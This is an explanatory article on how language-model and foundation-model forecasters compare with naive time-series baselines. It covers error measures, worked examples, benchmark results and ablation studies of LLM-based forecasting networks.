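# Do language model forecasters beat naive baselines on time series?

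## Naive forecasts and how a forecaster is scored against them

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as the monthly unemployment rate, a share's daily closing price or a city's hourly electricity use. Forecasting a time series means estimating values that nobody has observed yet. For most of the past century, forecasters relied on judgement or on statistical models fitted to the series itself. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict which text comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have also asked them to predict the next number in a series or the probability of an event.

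A forecaster's error means little until it is compared with the error of a very simple method. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow's level of a share index with an average error of 0.8% does about as well as using today's level as the forecast, because an index seldom moves more than about 1% in a day. Using today's value is a naive baseline, a forecasting rule with no model of the world. It sets the minimum a forecaster must beat. Naive baselines differ greatly in accuracy, so a model can easily beat one and lose to another.

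### How a language model makes a forecast

The most direct way to forecast with a language model is to write the past values as text and let the model continue them. The model processes text as tokens, the short pieces that a tokenizer cuts it into. A tokenizer designed for words can split neighbouring numbers such as 1,234 and 1,235 in different places, so that they no longer resemble each other. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey the remedies in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. LLMTime puts a space between the digits, which gives each digit its own token but makes the prompt longer. PromptCast puts the numbers in a sentence that ends in a question, so the prompt also describes what they measure. In their assessment, neither format has been shown to beat a strong numerical baseline.

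An agent takes steps between the question and the forecast. It may search the web, run code or call a statistical model, and each result enters its context before it chooses the next step. Xu and colleagues treat the plain prompt as the limiting case of an agent, which calls the model once and can only answer. Both are prompted language models, meaning that a general language model receives the series, and perhaps some text, in its prompt. The appeal of this approach is that the model can use text. A policy announcement or an outbreak report can change the outlook before any effect appears in the numbers, and a purely numerical model cannot use it unless somebody first turns it into a variable.

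Other researchers build a language model into a forecasting network and then train the network. They typically freeze most of the language model and train small layers around it, which convert stretches of the series into the model's internal representation and convert the output back into numbers. It is unclear whether the language model helps. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed it from several such forecasters and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved.

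Time-series foundation models are trained on numeric series from many fields instead of on text, and can then forecast a new series without further training. Examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and, despite its name, Nixtla's TimeGPT. Their engineering does come from language models. Chronos, for example, uses the architecture of the language model T5, sorts numerical values into bins and uses the bins as its vocabulary. The time-series models that Xu and colleagues list range from 2.6 million parameters (Reverso) to 8.3 billion (Timer-S1), far fewer than the leading language models have. Results for Chronos are therefore not evidence of how well ChatGPT can forecast from a column of figures, or vice versa.

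### The four rules

Let a series have the observed values y(0), y(1), up to y(T), which makes T past changes. The horizon h is how far ahead the forecast reaches, in steps. As a small example, take a shop that sold 100, 104, 103, 107 and 112 units in five successive months, and that then goes on to sell 115, 114 and 119. Three of the naive rules give these forecasts for the last three months:

| Rule | Forecast of y(T+h) | Forecasts | Average miss |
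|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | y(T) | 112, 112, 112 | 4 |
| Last-change | y(T) + h × [y(T) − y(T−1)] | 117, 122, 127 | 6 |
| Mean-drift | y(T) + h × [y(T) − y(0)] / T | 115, 118, 121 | 2 |

The no-change forecast (also called the persistence, last-value or random-walk forecast) predicts the last observed value for every future month. The last-change forecast adds the latest change, here +5, at every step. The mean-drift forecast adds the average past change, here +3, at every step. That average depends only on the first and last observations, because the intermediate values cancel when the changes are added up, so the mean-drift forecast extends the straight line between those two points.

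The seasonal naive forecast is used for series with a regular cycle. If the cycle has p steps, the forecast for T+h is y(T + h − p(k+1)), where k is the whole-number part of (h−1)/p. Including k makes the forecast go back enough cycles to reach an observed value. For hourly electricity demand, p is 24, so the forecast for 30 hours ahead has k = 1 and uses y(T−18), the demand at the same hour two days before the target.

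Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook page *Some simple forecasting methods*, apply the no-change and mean-drift rules to 200 days of Google's share price, and remark that such a method is sometimes the best one available. The naive forecast also depends on whether the series is written as levels or growth rates. If an economy grew by 1% last quarter, a no-change forecast of its *growth rate* is another 1%, which is a last-change forecast of the level of output. A no-change forecast of the level would be zero growth. Two papers can therefore both report beating "the naive forecast" when they used different baselines. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, use the growth-rate version for New Zealand's output, as is usual for GDP.

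### Measuring the error

The last column of the table is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign. The no-change forecast misses by 3, 2 and 7 units, so its mean absolute error is 4. Many studies use the mean squared error or its square root, which give more weight to a single large miss.

The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to a baseline's error, so a score above zero means the forecaster beat the baseline. In the shop example, the mean-drift forecast scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 against the no-change forecast, and the last-change forecast scores 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. A forecaster can score above zero simply because the baseline is weak. For example, the no-change forecast scores 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 against the last-change forecast.

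Averaging raw errors in units sold with raw errors in percentage points of inflation is not meaningful, and percentage errors become very large or undefined when the true value is at or near zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected that the measures used in earlier forecasting competitions could be infinite or undefined in common situations, and proposed a scaled error instead. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecaster's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error of one-step-ahead no-change forecasts on the past data. In the shop example, the absolute monthly changes in the past data were 4, 1, 4 and 5 units, which average 3.5, so the mean-drift forecast has a MASE of 2/3.5 = 0.57 and the no-change forecast has a MASE of 4/3.5 = 1.14. Forecasts several steps ahead are harder than the one-step forecasts in the denominator,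 so a forecaster with a MASE above 1 may still have beaten the no-change forecast at the same horizon. Checking this requires the no-change forecast's own MASE at that horizon.

Forecasts on yes-or-no questions need a different measure, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which is smallest at p = q, so honest probabilities do best on average and exaggerated ones do worse. On questions where 30% of events happen, always answering 30% averages 0.21, which makes the base rate a harder baseline to beat than 50%.

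In a back-test, researchers ask for forecasts of outcomes that are already known, such as last year's inflation. In a live test, they record the forecast before the outcome exists. Look-ahead leakage occurs when the forecaster gets information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from, through its training data or search.

Back-tests are quick and yield many data points, especially with a rolling origin, where the tester repeatedly moves the forecast date forward and requests a new forecast. The other common choice that Hewamalage and colleagues discuss in their review of forecast evaluation is a fixed origin, which tests a single forecast date that may fall in a calm or a turbulent period. The drawback of back-testing is leakage. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that leakage also affects pretrained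 numerical models, because a model trained on one series through the pandemic has learned something about every other series that the pandemic hit.

A weak test can also make a useless forecaster look good without any leakage. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, looked at how papers on neural networks for share prices inflate their results. Some smooth the test outcomes before scoring, so the network is scored against a smoother curve than the real price. Some train many copies of the network and report the best, and some leave out the no-change forecast. They write that these practices together can make a forecast that is statistically indistinguishable from no-change appear to cut error by 30–40%. This is hard to spot on a chart because a line that copies yesterday's price follows today's price closely.

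### When each rule wins

How much room does a naive rule leave for a better forecaster? For one simple kind of series the answer is exact. Suppose the series moves each period by a fixed amount m, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation s, and suppose the shocks are independent of each other:

y(t) = y(t−1) + m + shock(t)

This is a random walk with drift m and shocks of variance s². After h more periods, the series equals y(T) + hm plus the sum of h new shocks. Nobody can forecast those shocks, and their variances add up, so they contribute hs² to every forecaster's expected squared error. Forecasters can therefore differ only in how accurately they estimate hm.

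The no-change forecast ignores the drift and so misses by a further hm. Its expected squared error is

h²m² + hs².

The mean-drift forecast estimates m by the average of the T past changes. That average equals m plus the average of T past shocks, which has variance s²/T. The forecast multiplies the estimate by h, so the variance of the mistake grows by h². Past and future shocks are independent, which means that no cross term appears, and the expected squared error is

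hs² + h²s²/T.

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derive the same result in the form hs²(1 + h/T), and stress how much depends on estimating the trend accurately. The last-change forecast is the same procedure with one past change in place of T of them, so T = 1 gives

hs² + h²s².

Now let m = 1, s = 3 and T = 25. Five steps ahead, the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 25 + 45 = 70, the mean-drift forecast 45 + 9 = 54, and the last-change forecast 45 + 225 = 270. Other horizons follow in the same way:

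| Expected squared error | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 10 | 70 | 580 |
| Mean-drift (25 past changes) | 9.36 | 54 | 324 |
| Last-change | 18 | 270 | 3,780 |
| Drift known exactly | 9 | 45 | 180 |

The formulas imply that mean-drift beats no-change when m² exceeds s²/T, and that last-change beats no-change only when m² exceeds s². Neither condition depends on the horizon. In the example, mean-drift needs more than nine past changes to beat no-change, and it has 25. Last-change would need a drift larger than the typical shock, which means a series that moves in nearly the same way every period. Here the latest change is mostly noise, and last-change multiplies that noise by the horizon. Beating last-change by a wide margin on a noisy series is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

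The bottom row of the table shows the maximum possible skill. Even someone who knew the drift exactly would cut the squared error of the no-change forecast by only 10% at one step and 36% at five. In general, the maximum is hm²/(hm² + s²), where h is the number of steps ahead, m is the drift per step and s is the standard deviation of the steps. For a share index that gains 0.03% on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1%, the maximum at one day is below 0.1%. The mean-drift forecast would need more than 1,100 trading days of data, or more than four years, before one could expect it to beat no-change. If daily prices are close to a random walk, a claimed improvement of 30% on the next day's level most likely comes from a fault in the test.

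The same calculation applies to yes-or-no questions. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the chance that the series in the example is higher after five steps is about 77%. A forecaster who knew this would have an expected Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. One step ahead, the chance is 63% and the expected score is 0.233. So on short-horizon questions about whether a noisy series will rise, even a forecaster who knows the process perfectly gets a score that looks barely better than guessing.

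Real series are often not random walks with a constant drift, which gives a good forecaster more room to beat naive rules. If the slope wanders, so that one period's change is the best guess for the next one's, the last-change forecast becomes the right rule. If the series instead fluctuates around a fixed level or line, every rule that starts from the last value carries that value's accidental deviation into the future. Clements and Hendry show that, when the slope is known, the expected squared error of such a rule is twice that of the true line at every horizon. With estimation from 25 past changes and a horizon of five, their approximations imply that treating a line as a random walk multiplies the expected squared error by about 1.9. The opposite mistake, fitting a line to a random walk, multiplies it by about 1.8.

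Neither choice is safe, then, and in short samples the two kinds of series are hard to tell apart from the numbers. This looks to me like the most plausible opening for a language model

 that knows what a series measures: an unemployment rate returns to familiar levels in a way that a share price does not, and a column of unlabelled figures does not show which of the two it is.

### Why the rules are hard to beat

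The no-change forecast has no parameters to estimate, so it makes no estimation error. When a series jumps to a new level and stays there, the no-change forecast is back on target one step later, while a model fitted to the old level can keep missing for a long time. Clements and Hendry think such breaks are a likely main cause of failure in economic forecasts from fitted models.

Naive forecasts are also hard to beat in financial markets because traders act on any pattern they can see and so remove it. The best-known demonstration is *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), which tested the leading models of exchange rates. These models explain a currency's value by variables such as money supplies, interest rates and national incomes. The paper used them to forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark and the yen from one to twelve months ahead.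 The no-change forecast did as well as any of them, even though the models fitted past data well and were given the actual future values of their explanatory variables, which no real forecaster has.

Outside the markets, naive forecasts are more often hard to beat because data are scarce. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues summarise many evaluations in which forecasts of GDP growth more than one quarter ahead seldom beat a random walk. In *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2026) had 19 annual observations for each of the two groups of new students they forecast at one university. They note that on series this short and noisy, more complex models tend to fit the noise and lose to the no-change forecast. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen report in the open textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* that about half of business forecasts also did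 not beat the no-change forecast.

Statisticians did not readily accept that simple methods could match sophisticated ones. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* traces the first serious comparison of methods to David Reid's doctoral work at Nottingham and describes the controversy over the early contests. The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982 with 1,001 series from business and economics, settled the matter for many forecasters. Contestants received only the history of each series and forecast values that the organisers held back. Statistically sophisticated methods did not reliably beat simple ones, and the M3 competition of 2000, with 3,003 series, gave much the same result. Green and Armstrong (2015) later collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. They count as simple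 any method that a decision-maker can readily understand, which includes much more than naive rules. They suspect that complex methods remain in use because journals reward them and clients find them reassuring.

In the M4 competition of 2018, 50 participants submitted a full set of forecasts for its 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis and colleagues, 2018) reports that only one of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Naïve2, the no-change forecast adjusted for seasonality. But the winner, by Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, combined a statistical model with a neural network. It was close to 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of simple statistical methods, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*. Combinations of mostly statistical methods took 12 of the top 17 places.

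Machine learning won outright in the M5 competition, where contestants forecast retail sales. As Makridakis and colleagues describe in *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), contestants had thousands of related series and outside variables as well as each product's own history. The leading entries used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. They trained on all the products together, so that one product's history could inform the forecast for another. The sales data had many repeated patterns, and there were no traders to remove those patterns by acting on them, whereas Meese and Rogoff had only a few noisy series from a competitive market. M6 returned to financial markets and also scored investment decisions, and there good forecasts did not reliably lead to profitable decisions.

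Pretrained models extend the M5 approach by learning from series far outside the task at hand. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, calls them a real shift in how organisations produce forecasts but "not yet a demonstrated shift" in how accurate forecasts are in general. His main complaint, following a critique by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir, is that papers on these models routinely compare them with badly tuned classical methods and then claim that the new models are better. He advises organisations to run rolling-origin back-tests on their own data, because a leaderboard average over many fields can hide poor results on the kind of series they need to forecast.

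## Forecasting from the numbers alone: tests on past series

The easiest way to test a forecaster is a back-test. If the forecaster gets no news, and perhaps not even a label for the figures, a back-test measures only how well it can extend a series of numbers.

The most informative test would run the no-change, last-change and mean-drift forecasts on the same series, but researchers usually run only one rule, and they choose different ones. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides every error by that of the seasonal naive forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) measures skill against the no-change forecast, though its models also receive future events. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) includes a momentum rule, which forecasts that a share's recent return will continue and so resembles the last-change and mean-drift forecasts. Other well-known papers compare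 language models only with fitted models in their main results. Readers therefore have to judge language models against the three rules using tests on different series.

### How LLMTime turns digits into a forecast

Much of the interest in prompting language models with bare numbers goes back to LLMTime, which Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no training on the series it forecasts. LLMTime only formats the past values as text and converts the model's output back into numbers.

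LLMTime first rescales the series, so that the numbers do not take up more digits than they need. It sets the scale by a high percentile of the past values instead of the maximum. A few of the largest values then run to an extra digit, and the prompt contains examples of a number getting longer, which the model can imitate if the series reaches a new high. LLMTime next rounds every value to the same number of decimals and drops the decimal point. Finally it separates the values with commas and, for some models, puts a space between the digits. Without the rescaling, the five months of shop sales from the earlier example would become

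1 0 0 , 1 0 4 , 1 0 3 , 1 0 7 , 1 1 2 ,

and the language model's task is to continue this text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and asks for the next. Each digit narrows the forecast tenfold: the first settles the hundreds, the second the tens, the third the units. The probabilities over three digits thus amount to a distribution over a thousand possible values, and the distribution can have any shape, including two separate peaks. A comma ends the value, and the program continues until it has as many values as the horizon requires.

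Because one run gives only one possible future, LLMTime repeats the run, say 20 times, and uses the median value at each future step as its point forecast. The median protects against occasional errors in the generated digits. If 19 runs give 115 for the next month and one run adds a stray digit and gives 1,150, the mean is about 167, but the median is still 115. The median also suits scoring by mean absolute error, because no other single number has a lower expected absolute error.

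Gruver and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 forecast about as well as models built and trained for the task, and sometimes better. They attributed this mainly to a preference for simple and repeating patterns, which models acquire by learning to predict text and which suits series with regular cycles. To check that GPT-3 was not reproducing series from its training data, they also tested it on short series recorded after its training ended, and it remained competitive. They also found that models with higher scores on a broad test of academic knowledge forecast better, and that the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant seemed to make forecasts worse.

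This comparison used fitted models such as ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its recent values and recent forecast errors. Matching them does not show that a language model beats the no-change forecast, because fitted models often do worse than that forecast on short or noisy series.

### Small noise and a fairer linear rival

Two years later, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the claim again with stronger competitors in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*. These included two specialised forecasting networks, iTransformer and PatchTST. Such networks learn from a long training history, while the language model gets only the values in its prompt, so Park and colleagues also trained two linear models, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, on those values alone.

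A prompt of 100 values is enough to train a linear model. If the model uses 24 past values to forecast the next 12, the 100 values contain 65 overlapping training examples of 36 values each. The model learns one weight for each combination of past value and forecast step, and applies the weights to the last 24 values to make its forecast.

Like this linear model, every naive rule is a weighted sum of past values. The no-change forecast puts a weight of 1 on the last value and 0 on the others. The last-change forecast for h steps ahead puts 1 + h on the last value and −h on the one before it. The mean-drift forecast uses only the first and last values, and the seasonal naive forecast puts a weight of 1 on a value from the last cycle. The single-shot linear model estimates its weights from the prompt instead of fixing them in advance. This should improve forecasts on a regular series, but on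 a very short or noisy one, estimation error may make the linear model less accurate than a naive rule.

The language models were often less accurate than even these simple models, and so much slower that the paper plots running time on a logarithmic scale. Park and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy to noise, because a small disturbance in the input can spoil the forecast. They tried several remedies, found none reliable, and concluded that training language models on numerical sequences is more promising than prompting them.

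Noise probably does this damage because the model works on written digits. The numbers 199 and 200 are nearly the same input to a linear model, but as text they share no digits. If a cycle repeats exactly, a language model can copy the earlier cycle digit by digit, which is the kind of repetition that training on text rewards. Once a little noise has changed the last digits, there is no exact earlier passage to copy.

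*Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) reports that adding noise to the series before prompting improves the forecasts, including on two new datasets that none of the models could have seen in training. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two seem to conflict. If a random change to the input improves the forecast, the forecast must have depended partly on accidental digits, which is the same weakness. The improvement is relative to the same language model without added noise, so it doesn't show whether the improved forecast beats a linear model or a naive rule.

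### Do newer models do better?

General models have improved greatly since GPT-3. The most useful recent evidence is the history-only part of *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 forecast from past values alone. The benchmark has 10,000 test windows from 20 datasets, with horizons from 30 to 900 steps. Liu and colleagues compute each forecaster's average scaled error in 78 groups of windows, divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's error in the same group, and combine the ratios with a geometric mean. With this mean, halving the error in one group and doubling it in another cancel out. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster beat the seasonal naive forecast.

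| Error relative to seasonal naive | Short horizons | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (time-series foundation model) | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Chronos-2 (time-series foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (prompted) | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (prompted) | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has an overall skill score of about 0.05 against the seasonal naive rule, and Claude Opus 4.8 has a negative one. Both beat the rule at short horizons but lose to it at medium and long ones. TimesFM-3, a far smaller network, has a skill score of 0.22 and beats the rule at every horizon.

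Part of the decline with horizon may come from the way a language model writes its forecast. It produces up to 900 values one after another, each based partly on the ones before it, so an early error can affect later values. A seasonal naive forecast avoids this problem because it copies observed values at every horizon.

Liu and colleagues kept a window only if every leading foundation model had made a large error on it, relative to the range of the true values. The foundation models still beat the language models on these windows, so their lead on ordinary series could well be larger. The effect on the comparison between language models and the seasonal naive rule is harder to judge. Many of the windows are difficult because the future departs from past cycles, which also makes the seasonal naive forecast worse. The benchmark also leaves out a no-change forecast, which would be harder to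 beat than the seasonal naive rule on any series without a cycle. When Liu and colleagues added a structured description of what was going to happen, the error of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 40.7%, so the weak results come from extrapolation, not from a general inability to produce sensible numbers.

An informal test that includes the no-change forecast points in the same direction. suzyahyah (2026), in *The Unreasonable Difficulty of Time Series Forecasting*, prompted Claude Opus and Claude Haiku to continue series of hourly and daily data, electricity use, exchange rates and the price of bitcoin, and compared them with statistical methods, trained networks and foundation models. On series with strong, stable cycles, the seasonal naive rule and the foundation models won by large margins. On many of the others, the sophisticated models were not much better than naive ones, because their forecasts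 often trended in the wrong direction. A blog test of six datasets is limited evidence, but its explanation fits how a random walk behaves, since following a trend adds error when the trend is mostly noise.

Share prices are the hardest case. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* scores forecasts on both direction and size. In the most recent test period, the momentum rule scored 42.5, ahead of GPT-5.6 at 38.6, Claude Fable 5 at 36.2 and GLM-5.3 at 28.1. The three models predicted a gain on about 70% of the tasks, but only 51% of the shares rose. Their scores were 15 to 45 points higher in the first test period than in the third, so an average over all periods would overstate their recent performance.

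The paper also lists the small size of the forecasts as a weakness, since the typical forecast was only 0.37 to 0.44 times the size of the actual move, but I doubt this is a fault.

If a share gains 0.03% on an average day with a standard deviation of 1%, the best possible forecast is 0.03%, while the typical daily move is about 0.67% up or down. The ratio of the best forecast to the typical move is about 0.04. The ratio is higher for longer horizons and stronger signals, but a forecast of something mostly random should be much smaller than the outcome. A score that rewards matching the size of the move therefore encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

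Greater general ability does not reliably help either. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) scored forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and found that more capable models did worse on series whose growth accelerates and may abruptly stop, as in epidemics and financial bubbles. Gruver and colleagues had found in 2023 that stronger models forecast better on ordinary series. Of the naive rules, the last-change forecast follows accelerating growth most closely but makes the largest error when the growth stops.

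*TFRBench* (2026) tests whether written reasoning improves numerical forecasts by running Gemini and Claude models with and without an instruction to reason step by step before they answer. It compares them with three numerical forecasting models: TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and ARIMA. The no-change and mean-drift forecasts are special cases of ARIMA, but a fitted ARIMA model may take a different form and do worse than either.

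### Taking the language model out

When a forecasting network that contains a language model beats another method, the language model may not be the reason, since the surrounding layers can also forecast. An ablation study tests this by removing or replacing one component, retraining the network and comparing the errors.

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed or replaced the language model in three popular forecasters: OneFitsAll and CALF, which use GPT-2, and Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA. They made three versions of each. The first had no language model, so the encoded series went straight to the output layer. The second replaced the language model with a single attention layer, which lets a network relate different parts of its input. The third replaced it with one small transformer block, which combines attention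 with a further processing layer. The replacements started from random values and had learned nothing from text.

Tan and colleagues compared the versions on 13 datasets with two error measures, giving 26 comparisons per forecaster. An altered version had the lowest error in all 26 for Time-LLM, in 22 for CALF and in 19 for OneFitsAll. Because three altered versions competed against one original, an altered version would come first in three-quarters of the comparisons, or 19.5 out of 26, if all four were equally good. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what one would expect if the language model made no difference. The counts suggest that it did harm only for Time-LLM and perhaps CALF. Even there the harm is small. Compared with the version that simply removed the language model, Time-LLM had a higher error in 16 comparisons, a lower error in 9 and the same error in one.

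The evidence that the language model adds nothing is stronger than the evidence that it hurts, and further tests support the first claim. Tan and colleagues tested whether what GPT-2 had learned from text was useful by training CALF with GPT-2's learned weights and again with random ones. Across eight datasets and two measures, the version that started from random weights and then trained on the series came first eight times, while the standard version came first three times.

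Another test shuffled the past values in the input. A forecaster that uses their order should do much worse after shuffling. If the language model added a special ability to represent order, shuffling should hurt the full network more than the version without a language model. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, shuffling the whole input raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% and the stripped version's by 56.0%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models have no special ability to represent order. The result is less clear on their weekly influenza data, where shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 99.0% and the stripped version's by 76.5%, though that dataset has only 966 time steps.

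A language model might still help when data are scarce, because it has already learned from other data. Tan and colleagues tested this by training on only 10% of each dataset. Time-LLM and its stripped version had eight wins each by the paper's count. For CALF, versions without GPT-2 did better in 12 of 14 cases.

With its language model, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, compared with about two minutes for the altered versions without it. Its forecasts took 28 times as long to compute.

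*Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) repeated the experiment on Time-LLM with similar results. On the same hourly transformer data, the average squared error was 0.426 with the language model, 0.417 with its weights randomized and 0.411 with the model removed. The Time-LLM paper had reported 0.408 for the full method. The rerun differed from the published result by more than removing the language model changed the error, so these small differences are weak evidence.

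### The case for keeping it

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that these negative findings come from tests that are too small. Earlier studies trained a separate network on each dataset and tested it on later values of the same dataset. Qiu and colleagues assembled 62 datasets with more than 8 billion observations and trained a single network on 55 of them. They then tested it in 17 scenarios, of which 10 used the held-out ends of training datasets and 7 used datasets excluded from training.

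Qiu and colleagues also compared two ways of connecting numbers to a language model, using all layers of GPT-2. In pre-alignment, the network converts each stretch of the series into a mixture of GPT-2's word representations before passing it to GPT-2, which stays frozen. In post-alignment, the stretches go in directly and GPT-2's weights change during training. For each design, they trained one version with GPT-2's learned weights, one with random weights and one without the language model.

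With pre-alignment, the version with learned weights had the lowest error in 6 of the 10 familiar scenarios and 6 of the 7 unfamiliar ones. With post-alignment, the counts were 7 of 10 and 5 of 7. Chance would give one-third, so the advantage is real, and it is largest on series whose behavior changes over time. On the NASDAQ stock data, the pre-aligned network's squared error was 0.735 with the language model and 1.854 without it. The pre-aligned network did better without the language model on the other four familiar scenarios, which have more regular series: electricity use, road traffic and two of the four electrical transformer datasets.

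In a further experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a router that sends each stretch of the series either through the language model or around it. In the pre-aligned network, the router sent 70% of the exchange-rate stretches through the language model but only 14% of the electricity stretches.

Several differences between the designs could explain why the two studies disagree:

| | Tan and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
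|---|---|---|
| Training data | One dataset at a time | 55 datasets together |
| Test data | Later values of the same dataset | Also 7 datasets absent from training |
| Language model | GPT-2 or LLaMA, in three published forecasters | All of GPT-2, in a new network |
| Replacement for the language model | Nothing, an attention layer or a small transformer | Nothing, or the same model with random weights |

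The most important of these is the training data. A small network can learn the daily cycle of one city's electricity use on its own, but learning from 55 unrelated datasets at once takes more capacity, and removing GPT-2 takes most of that capacity away. The stripped network might therefore have done poorly because it was smaller, not because it lacked training on text. The two random-weight versions control for size. In pre-alignment, the random weights stay frozen and transform the series in a fixed, arbitrary way. This version lost to the one without a language model in all 17 scenarios, so beating it is weak evidence that learning from text helps. In post-alignment, the random weights can learn, and GPT-2's learned weights still won 12 of 17 scenarios. This is the fairest evidence that learning from text helped, though some of the margins are modest. On NASDAQ, the squared error was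 0.749 with learned weights and 0.793 with random ones.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the model a text prompt, including the dataset's name, background information and summary statistics of the series. Forecasts were noticeably worse without the prompt, particularly on unfamiliar datasets, so some of the gain comes from the description of the data rather than the numbers. Replacing GPT-2 with the much stronger Qwen-3 brought no consistent improvement.

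The results conflict most on exchange rates. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, all three forecasters did better on this dataset without the language model. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, the language model cut the squared error from 0.385 to 0.332. But OneFitsAll without its language model, trained on exchange rates alone, had reached 0.323 over the same four horizons. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but it suggests that the language model in the larger study may have made up for accuracy lost by training on all the datasets at once.

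Neither paper's main results include a naive baseline. Without one, an ablation can show that one version of a network is better than another even when both are less accurate than the no-change forecast, which is most likely with exchange rates. The papers also contain little about the newest designs. Voss (2026), in *Time-Series AI Model Wins 3 Benchmarks Across Domains*, describes OpenTSLM TeeMoE, which adds three small sets of trained weights to a frozen Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. It ranked in the top three on GIFT-Eval, a broad forecasting benchmark that scores models relative to the seasonal naive forecast. A forecaster built on a language model can evidently compete with time-series foundation models, but the ranking does not show how much of the accuracy comes from what Qwen learned from text.

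### Datasets that suit simple models

Most of the datasets in these ablation studies come from a collection of nine that the field has used since about 2021. Four cover electricity transformers, and the others cover household and business electricity use, road traffic, weather, influenza-like illness and exchange rates. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that these datasets make poor tests because nearly all of them have strong cycles that persist from the training period into the test period.

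The argument rests on splitting a series into a repeating part and a remainder:

y(t) = P(t) + R(t), where P(t) = P(t − p)

Here p is the length of the cycle. The seasonal naive forecast copies an earlier value that has the same repeating part as the target, so that part cancels and the error is the difference between the two remainders.

If the remainder is independent noise with variance s², the seasonal naive forecast has an expected squared error of 2s², half from the unpredictable future noise and half from the noise in the copied value. Averaging the same hour over the last seven days reduces the second part to s²/7, for a total of about 1.14s². That average cuts the squared error of the seasonal naive forecast by 43%, and the best possible forecast would cut it by 50%, so a more sophisticated model has little room to improve on the average. A linear model can learn this average from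 the data. A large network that beats the seasonal naive forecast by 40% on such a series may have learned only to average past cycles.

Saqur and colleagues cite results that fit this account. In 2022 Zeng and colleagues found that one-layer linear models beat the leading transformer forecasters of the time on all nine datasets, often by a wide margin. SparseTSF, a later model with fewer than 1,000 parameters, separates out the cycle in much the same way and performs about as well as far larger networks. Researchers have nonetheless continued to present small reductions in squared error on these datasets as progress, almost always without a proper comparison with naive or classical methods. Saqur and colleagues want the datasets replaced or extended with series that contain sudden breaks, changing volatility and drifting relationships, and they want researchers to include simple baselines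 suited to each kind of series.

Unlike the other datasets in the collection, the exchange-rate data have no dependable cycle, so a no-change forecast is a strong baseline for them and a seasonal naive forecast is a poor one. Results that combine all nine datasets don't show this difference.

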